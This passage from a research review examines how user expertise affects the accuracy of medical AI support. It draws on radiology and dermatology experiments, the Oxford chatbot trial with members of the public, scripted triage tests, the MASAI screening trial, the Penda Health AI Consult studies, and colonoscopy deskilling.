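Six readers is a very small sample, though, and the researchers chose their dividing lines after seeing the results. They also identified the best readers from the same unaided readings used as the baseline, so luck in those readings may have made the fall look larger. They thought this unlikely because a reader's overall skill was not significantly related to the share of cancers found, but that is weak reassurance with 50 readers. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison, using a separate test to identify the skilled readers,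 before concluding that such programs harm them.

### Who is most accurate in the end

Less expert users can gain more from a system and still be less accurate than experts. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists did best after both right and wrong suggestions, but after right ones they led the inexperienced radiologists by less than three points.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists and other physicians only correct advice, and in some cases also marked where the problem was visible on the X-ray. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among the other physicians, who then performed on par with radiologists. The radiologists' own gain of 3.4% could have been due to chance.

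But an operator could have scored 100% in this experiment by accepting all the advice. The experiment shows that a non-specialist can make good use of correct advice, but not how well they would catch incorrect advice. Hospitals want an operator to check the advice because they cannot guarantee that it will always be correct.

Less expert doctors using AI can overtake experts at detecting skin cancer. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers that generalists detected from 64.6% to 92.5%, and the share that expert dermatologists detected only from 84.2% to 86.3%. However, the generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 points, meaning they raised more false alarms, while the experts' specificity stayed the same or improved.

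Whether the generalists improved overall depends on how common the disease is and how much each kind of error matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have skin cancer. With AI, the generalists would find about 14 more cancers and wrongly suspect about 60 more healthy patients. Their accuracy would fall by almost five points, but many patients would accept a few unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found. The underlying studies all used curated images, and a doctor in a busy clinic would see worse images and fewer cancers.

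Tschandl's team found that AI support could also bring less experienced people up to expert level on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. This result is encouraging, but the task was rather easy because the photographs included no melanomas and few other malignant lesions.

The three comparisons give different answers, and each has an exception.

| Question | Usual answer | Example | Exception |
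|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most from mostly right advice? | Less expert users | *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*: gains of 17% at low competence, 6% at high | Yu and colleagues: experience did not predict benefit |
| Who loses most from wrong advice? | Less expert users | Dratsch and colleagues: the inexperienced were right 19.8% of the time, the very experienced 45.5% | Povyakalo and colleagues: the six best readers lost most |
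| Who is most accurate in the end? | Experts | Dratsch and colleagues: the very experienced led after right and wrong suggestions | *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway*: generalists found more cancers, with more false alarms |

Judging by the first row alone, a hospital might give the program to junior doctors, who will improve most. The second row is a reason to have a senior colleague available for cases the program gets wrong, although neither doctor will know in advance which cases those are.

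### Whether experts discount good advice

An expert can also be a worse operator if pride leads him to dismiss a program that is more accurate than he is, because he gives up accuracy that a humbler user would have gained. Gaube and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research in which people were more willing to follow an algorithm than a person, but less so when they had high domain expertise.

In their own experiment, radiologists rated advice about half a point lower if it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they followed it just as often. The other physicians showed no significant preference. In the 2023 experiment, radiologists did not rate the AI's advice lower, and they were more confident in their diagnoses when they believed an AI had advised them. A survey of radiologists' opinions about AI would therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

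Some distrust comes from experience with other systems. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, a senior radiologist noted that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection programs and might therefore be prejudiced against AI. Such caution was perhaps reasonable with the old programs, but it can lead a radiologist to reject good advice from a better one.

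In Tschandl's data, experts resisted the network's advice more than beginners did, with some justification. Experts changed their first diagnosis in 14.7% of cases after seeing the network's probabilities, compared with 26.0% for the least experienced group. The researchers used the speed of an answer as a rough sign of confidence. Experts whose diagnosis differed from the network's switched 29.8% of the time when they were confident and 53.9% when they were unsure.

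Experts gained 13.4 points from the network when they were unsure, but had no measurable benefit when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that highly confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it at all. This advice is sensible for people whose confidence is usually justified, but would be dangerous for beginners. The least experienced participants, however, made the opposite mistake and tended to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment even when they were confident.

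Experts missed 15.8% of skin cancers without AI. AI lowered that figure by only 2.1 percentage points, or about an eighth, whereas it cut generalists' misses by more than three quarters. This looks like stronger evidence of stubbornness, but the experts may have improved so little because the AI missed the same cancers they did. Povyakalo and his co-authors found such an overlap in mammography, where the cancers that were difficult for skilled readers were also difficult for the program.

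The mammogram experiment distinguishes between these explanations better, because the researchers knew which suggestions were correct. Very experienced radiologists rejected slightly fewer of the correct suggestions than inexperienced ones did. If seniority made radiologists dismissive of good advice, the senior group should have rejected more of them. In radiology at least, experts seem to lose more accuracy by following bad advice than by refusing good advice.

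Whether an expert should have the last word remains an open question. HealthDay reports that in one comparison, the best AI model diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than physicians with less than three years of experience, but less accurately than those with more than ten. A beginner would do well to defer to that model in most disagreements, and a veteran would have better grounds for trusting their own judgment, though neither rule would hold if the model improved greatly.

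### Three things that "expert" can mean

These experiments mostly measure expertise by years of practice or medical specialty, which indicate knowledge of the field. An operator also needs skill at the specific task and knowledge of how the particular system fails. Someone can have any one of the three without the others.

Less expert users can learn a narrow skill quickly. Earlier work had shown that people often misdiagnose pigmented actinic keratoses, skin lesions caused by long exposure to the sun. When Tschandl's team examined which parts of the image influenced their network, they found that it relied on the surrounding skin more for these lesions than for others. The skin around such a lesion always has sun damage, but a person concentrating on the lesion may overlook it. The researchers taught medical students to look for this damage, and the students' accuracy on these lesions rose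 from 32.5% to 47.3%.

Gaube and colleagues found large differences between the results of right and wrong advice in two chest X-ray cases. These cases involved areas where readers are known to often overlook disease, behind the heart and at the tips of the lungs. A doctor who knows this can check both places whatever the advice is. This is a small piece of knowledge that a physician could have without being a radiologist.

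Even within one case, an operator may need separate skills for interpreting an image and deciding what to do about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes residents who classified breast images while seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. When the AI was wrong and the resident still classified the image correctly, the resident changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents combined a wrong classification with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The residents in Southern and Arnsten's trial who misjudged the heart tracing's implications for treatment had the same trouble, which a test of image reading alone would not have revealed in either group.

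Knowledge of the system is harder to study, and researchers have mostly used rough substitutes for it. The mammography pilot study sensibly recorded experience of the task and experience with AI tools separately. In the 2023 chest X-ray experiment, physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate. But radiologists reported more of this knowledge than the other physicians, and all the advice was correct, so the result could reflect skill at reading X-rays or a greater willingness to accept AI advice.

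In Yu's experiment, earlier experience with AI tools did not predict how much radiologists benefited from the model. A radiologist may have used several AI products without learning anything about the errors of this one. All the radiologists also received training on the model and saw examples of its predictions, but they still benefited less the further its estimate was from the truth. A few examples apparently did not teach them to recognise a bad estimate.

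The comparisons of students with faculty, or of beginners with veterans, vary the medical knowledge that McCarthy expected of a user but hardly vary the user's understanding of the program's limitations. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study could not have understood the AI's limitations, because the AI did not exist. Their poor performance after wrong suggestions shows that long experience is not enough by itself, but it is not a fair test of an expert who has learned where the system fails.

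To run that test, researchers would have to teach some specialists and some non-specialists how one system fails, and leave comparable groups untaught. They could use the calibration phase that Gaube and colleagues suggest, in which doctors work through test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. If this training worked, a general physician who had seen a program miss disease at the tips of the lungs might operate it more safely in those cases than a radiologist who had not. The training would need new cases whenever the developer changed the model, because an update can fix old failures and introduce new ones.

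## Trials in which the public uses the system without an expert

In the experiments described so far, even the least expert operator was a medical student or a junior doctor. Many people with no medical training now ask language models about their own symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day.

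These users operate the system alone, and nobody with medical knowledge is there to notice that something is missing.

### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest user study of language models as medical helpers for the public. The University of Oxford team recruited 1,298 people online to represent the British adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain, each giving the person's symptoms, medical history and way of life. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as call an ambulance, see a GP or stay at home. A panel of doctors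 had decided the right course of action in advance.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine. The researchers also entered the full scenarios directly into the models. The results below come from *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), a Reuters report printed in The Express Tribune, and from Science News.

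| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group, mostly using web search | over 40% | at least as often as participants using a model |

The second column matters more to a patient than the first, despite the fall of 60 points in the first. Someone with bleeding on the brain who goes straight to hospital has done the right thing even if he thinks he has meningitis. Participants did only about 12 points worse than the models at choosing the next step, because the models were not very good at it either. A participant who entered every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong more than four times in ten.

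So the trial exposed a weakness in the models as well as in their operators. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, offers a likely reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, she said, and much less from the judgement doctors acquire through experience.

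### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. According to The Star, users seemed to have made about half of the mistakes. One participant wrote of severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that would probably have led the model to the right diagnosis.

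The scenario gave this participant those facts, but he did not know that they mattered. Unlike INTERNIST-1, a language model can take in anything the user types, though the user has to know which facts to include.

Two other participants had the same scenario, which described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have killed a real patient. The other participant wrote that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o said to go to an emergency room.

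Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such a small change in wording altered the advice so much. The change did add medical information, since only the second participant mentioned that the pain began suddenly. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is alarming enough that a doctor would have asked how it started or sent the patient to hospital anyway, and GPT-4o did neither.

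A physician using the same model would probably have mentioned the sudden onset. A physician who forgot to mention it would still have been reluctant to accept "migraine" for a patient who could not bend his neck. The lay participant didn't mention the onset and lacked the medical knowledge to recognize the error.

Other conversations failed after the model had given a good answer. Participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some also struggled to interpret the options a chatbot offered or misunderstood its advice. Bean and colleagues report that answers often mixed good and poor recommendations, which users had trouble telling apart.

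Doctors who reach a wrong conclusion when the system has given the right one have usually disagreed with it, but lay users can also go wrong by failing to recognise which of several suggestions is the important one.

### Judging an answer without medical knowledge

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this ability separately by removing the conversation. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and generated an answer to each with GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians assessed the model's answers, and the researchers sorted the answers by accuracy, high or low. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or the model, without knowing which. They were to imagine being the patient asking their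 own doctor.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. If calling an answer invalid counts as rejecting it, they rejected 13% of the less accurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones. Their sensitivity was therefore about 0.5, close to the illustrative lay user's 0.36 and far below the illustrative doctor's 1.64.

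However, an answer went into the "low accuracy" group even if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth approved it, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the model's, which may explain why they trusted those answers less. The doctors typed short replies on a website, some with spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences.

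Clear writing is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, but lay readers may rely on it because they have no better one. In a further experiment, the researchers labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more if they believed a doctor had written them, but the label made no detectable difference to their trust in inaccurate ones. Telling readers that an answer comes from an AI may do little to make them doubt an inaccurate one.

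### Scripted tests of urgency

Before chatbots, people could use symptom checkers, which are websites or apps that ask for symptoms and return possible diagnoses with advice on how soon to seek care. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes the first systematic audit, from 2015, which used 45 written cases. An unrelated researcher entered them all, and most later studies used the same procedure. According to *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, studies over the following decade found that the products varied widely and that their advice on urgency was usually more accurate than their diagnoses.

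Researchers have tested health chatbots by writing the messages themselves. Such a test can show what a chatbot advises for a given description of a problem, but not whether patients would describe the problem differently or misread the reply.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

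The 51.6% represents 33 errors in 64 responses, all from four cases of two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the chatbot flagged that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood but did not treat this as proof that his breathing was failing. It told most of these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

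A separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, produced no errors of this kind in 128 responses. With both sets combined, the error rate would be 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the service would fail real patients, because the cases weren't chosen to match the emergencies people actually bring to it. The contrast between the two sets is more informative, because ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with well-known signs but missed ones where the danger lay in how the illness was progressing. A lay user would probably find the second kind hard to recognise too.

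The chatbot's recommendations also depended on what the message included. When a relative or friend in the message played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all of the recommendations stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable, but a doctor entering the case would have left out the relative's opinion. For harmless complaints, the chatbot recommended more care than necessary in 34.4% of responses when it had laboratory results and vital signs, and in 95.3% when it had only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home can give it.

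Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when the service showed a crisis helpline banner to patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. An operator can learn to work around a consistent limit, but nobody could have predicted that adding normal results would remove the banner.

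Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned whether the headline rate reflected the chatbot's ability or the test's format. Unlike ordinary conversations with chatbots, the prompts had required a single letter as the answer, restricted the chatbot to the information in the message, and forbidden it to ask questions. In their first experiment, which used an asthma case of their own, three of five newer models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could answer in prose.

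They then put the original 60 cases to six newer models, and this time answering in prose did not help. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the exact original prompts. When the same facts were written in a patient's style, the figure was 50% if the models answered freely and 21% if they had to answer with a letter.

All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which was scored one category below "emergency department now". For a patient struggling to breathe, "today" is much better advice than "within two days", though he might still wait until the evening. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so they cannot say that its rate was wrong. But their results are a reason not to treat 51.6% as a general failure rate for health chatbots.

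They also note that 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. They consider this normal in a conversation, but a one-message test cannot give credit for it. *CARE-Bench* is more critical of similar answers. Its example is a reply about dizziness that combined self-care advice, a list of circumstances requiring urgent care, and a request for more information, so a lay user could not easily tell what to do now. Which view is better depends on whether the user can check the condition. Most people know whether they have fainted, but few could say whether their breathing is "laboured".

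Later scripted tests give very different error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing and the lungs. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 each caught all 28 emergencies, but they assigned the right level of urgency in only 42.0% and 45.5% of all responses, and on average they overestimated it. A chatbot can avoid missing emergencies by sending too many people to hospital, and a user sent there unnecessarily may ignore the next warning.

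### Chatbots that interview the user

Andrew Bean, the Oxford trial's lead author, told the New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, rather than expect users to craft the perfect question. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model used in the trial, and that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask follow-up questions. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure whether the models ask the right questions.

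Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, studied whether people would tolerate a chatbot's questions. Their team at Google built a "Wayfinding AI" that seeks details the user has not mentioned, and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was based on. In the largest of their four studies, 130 people asked both chatbots a health question of their own, in random order, and rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. MYCIN's long list of questions had irritated physicians, but patients seem more willing to answer questions about their own illness.

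These ratings measure satisfaction, and Shekar's readers were satisfied with poor answers too. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google study, measured accuracy. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. In the first version, the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The second asked a fixed set of questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse. The third could skip questions that did not apply. The last two chose their own questions.

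Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants what diagnosis they had received from a doctor or other provider. They counted the chatbot as right if its list of five possibilities included that diagnosis. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one in which the user led. Among those four, the versions that asked standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the versions that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

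The version with fixed questions, which works much like MYCIN, did some of the work that free conversation had left to the user. This is good evidence that a program can supply part of what the lay operator lacks.

Clinicians who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists were less accurate than the chatbot. Another clinician, who did not know who had written each list, ranked the chatbot's list best of the three in over half of cases. An expert therefore added nothing by reviewing a finished interview. But these clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine the patient, which is where an expert operator can contribute most.

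The study has several weaknesses. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, so it cannot show how the chatbot did with people who recovered at home without seeing a doctor. Some participants reported a diagnosis at the start, and may already have learned from a doctor which symptoms mattered. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts of what the doctor had said.

More importantly, users can still make the wrong decision when a list of five diagnoses includes the right one. Five named possibilities misled even the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment, and the Oxford participants often failed to use correct suggestions. Breda and colleagues improved the conversation that leads to the answer, but their accuracy figures do not measure what users did with it.

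### Compared with a web search, or with nothing

The 1980s argument for giving expert systems to the public still applies to people who cannot see a doctor within the week. A chatbot is free or cheap, and it is available at night. For these people, it should be compared with using a search engine, asking a relative or waiting.

The Oxford trial compared people who used chatbots with a control group who searched the web, and neither group had an expert's help. Chatbot users named the right condition less often, a difference that Mahdi called statistically meaningful, and were no better at choosing the next step. The results for these 2024 models therefore do not support the argument that the public should have access to chatbots because they work better than search engines.

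A search engine is also a weak baseline. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which few people changed their diagnosis or their decision about care after searching the web, and any benefit was small. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review of research on judging urgency, in which lay people without any tool were right 47% to 62% of the time. The review found that lay people, symptom checkers and language models were all moderately accurate. A person without any tool may therefore have lost little by not having one of the chatbots in the trial.

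David Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University, responded to the trial by advising people to trust only reliable sources such as Britain's National Health Service. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) tested the service's NHS 111 online symptom checker, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated cases. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 underestimated one. NHS 111 assessed the other five cases correctly, but the chatbots sometimes recommended emergency care unnecessarily. The study had only ten cases and one researcher, so it shows only that a chatbot's errors need to be compared with those of the service it would replace.

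Limited evidence from everyday use also suggests that giving such tools to the public changes the care they receive. Sayres and colleagues mention an app that assesses photographs of skin, whose use was associated with more insurance claims for skin cancers. The app may have led people to treatment they would otherwise have missed, or found growths that would never have harmed them. People already worried about a mole may also have been more likely to use it.

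The case for public access is stronger in October 2026 than the Oxford results alone suggest, because chatbots can now interview their users and are more accurate when they do. But the two Google studies compared one chatbot with another. Researchers would have to repeat the Oxford trial with an interviewing chatbot to show that people are better off using one than using a search engine.

### Acted illness and real illness

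Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford research network on AI in medicine, objected that participants in the Oxford trial asked about made-up scenarios and might have behaved differently when asking about their own health. The studies in this section differ in who wrote the messages and who, if anyone, was ill.

| Study | Who wrote to the chatbot | Whose symptoms | Did anyone decide without a chatbot, for comparison? |
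|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial (Bean and colleagues) | Members of the public | A written scenario's | Yes, mostly with web search |
| Shekar and colleagues | Nobody; the public rated finished answers | Strangers' | No, but readers also rated doctors' answers |
| Sayres and colleagues | Members of the public | Their own | No |
| Breda and colleagues | Members of the public | Their own | No |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Researchers | Invented | No |
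| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Researchers, with help from a language model | Invented | No |
| Brown | A researcher | Invented | No, but the NHS 111 checker judged the same cases |

Acting out an illness could distort the results in either direction. The participants had a doctor's organised description in front of them, which should have made their task easier than that of a real patient, who has to notice his symptoms and put them into words. But a participant with no pain and nothing at stake may stop after one answer, while a frightened patient would go on asking. A participant also can't answer questions about anything the scenario leaves out, whereas a patient can press on his stomach and report where it hurts.

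The first two differences also apply to people using a search engine, so they cast more doubt on the trial's percentages than on its comparison between the groups. The last difference matters mainly for a chatbot that asks questions. If the scenario has gaps, participants can't answer many of those questions, so a trial of that kind might underrate the newer chatbots.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their scripted messages made the test easier than real life, because consumers leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that consumers can also answer follow-up questions, which the scripts did not allow. The Oxford transcripts support Ramaswamy and colleagues, and the Fitbit study supports Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the chatbot asks follow-up questions.

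A written scenario also stops at one moment, whereas a real headache gets worse or goes away. A patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may still go to hospital a few hours later because he can no longer stand, or the reassurance may lead him to wait too long. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes if the study ends when the participant picks an answer. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Symptom checkers* that neither written cases nor patients recruited at clinics are enough to judge a tool that people use at home. They want researchers to enrol people before they fall ill and have them record their symptoms and the care they use.

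## Records from clinics, public agencies and courts

Clinics, public agencies and courts record what happens when people use expert systems in ordinary work with real patients, families and lawsuits. Researchers can't plant errors in such work, so they often don't know the right answer to a case. The people who used the system may also differ from those who didn't. Some records contain only failures, because no one records the wrong answers that operators quietly correct.

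### Deciding which mammograms need a second radiologist

The MASAI trial in Sweden's breast screening programme randomly assigned women to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

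*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced their reading by 44%.

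Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a better measure because they include cancers that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. In the latest results, sensitivity was also significantly higher in the AI group (by 6.7%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

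The second radiologist's time goes to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, much as the doctor in the earlier calculation did best by checking only the cases outside the system's domain. But a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't test the software without one. The trial also compared two ways of organizing the reading as a whole, and a good overall result doesn't show how often a radiologist corrected a misleading score.

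A new version of the software can change how well the arrangement works. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. In the comparison of versions, 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the remaining cancers (12.9% with version 1.7 and 6.5% with version 2.1) would have had only one reader.

### A program that checks the clinician

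Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses software to check its clinicians' decisions. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They see patients of every age with every kind of complaint, often without a senior colleague to consult.

Penda began with a rule-based system. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its electronic records to remind staff how to handle some common conditions, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The rules did little for the many patients whose problems they did not cover.

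In 2024 Penda added a language model that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The next version, AI Consult, runs automatically. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews the record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

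Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the program AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed it. The program could read only what she typed, so it depended on her to hear the sound and record it.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The comparison covered nearly 40,000 visits, and a panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the program. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that this meant one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.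 The two treatment figures imply that clinicians without the program made treatment errors in more than half of their visits.

When two raters judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only "fair" on the usual statistical scale. The raters also saw only notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have come from better note-writing. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

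Raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits in which AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% when it was red. The colour therefore helped to identify errors, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would have been wrong in about a third of the green visits.

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed over 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups drew on different mixes of clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The difference could still be due to chance, as the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures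 per 1,000 patients to one more.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases in which clinicians departed from some or all of the advice, the experts did not consider the other 521 departures justified.

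These clinicians mostly erred by not acting fully on correct advice, unlike the professionals in the automation bias experiments, who erred by following wrong advice. Some may have had reasons they didn't write down. In the 2025 study, one complained that AI Consult flagged injections in red even after he had recorded that the patient vomited everything and couldn't keep medication down.

Clinicians also needed encouragement to respond to alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, those with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the program ran but displayed nothing. Penda then made the program faster and more reliable, coached clinicians individually, and told them how they ranked against their peers. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. The later trial added no such incentives,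 which may be one reason its effect on patients was small or absent.

In the 2025 study, two patients died after AI Consult had produced alerts about their care, and reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The program was running in the background and had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but it did not show them to the clinician. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died under the care of a clinician who did have access. The alerts had recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing, but the program did not yet display alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

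### Skill after the AI is switched off

Using a system every day may change the operator's competence, which McCarthy's argument treats as fixed. Four colonoscopy centres in Poland began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues could compare the doctors' unaided performance before and after the AI arrived.

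The researchers measured how often a colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). If the fall was real, the doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined without AI, a drop of roughly a fifth. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes the doctors as experienced, so they were not trainees who had never learned to search for adenomas.

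The study was observational, a limit the researchers emphasise in the media release on Scimex. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else at the centres may have changed during those months. The figures also don't show whether doctors lost skill or made less effort. A doctor used to a program that highlights polyps may search less carefully when it is off, and might recover quickly once he notices. Another group, Okumura and colleagues, studied long-term use of similar software, and a commentary on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring.

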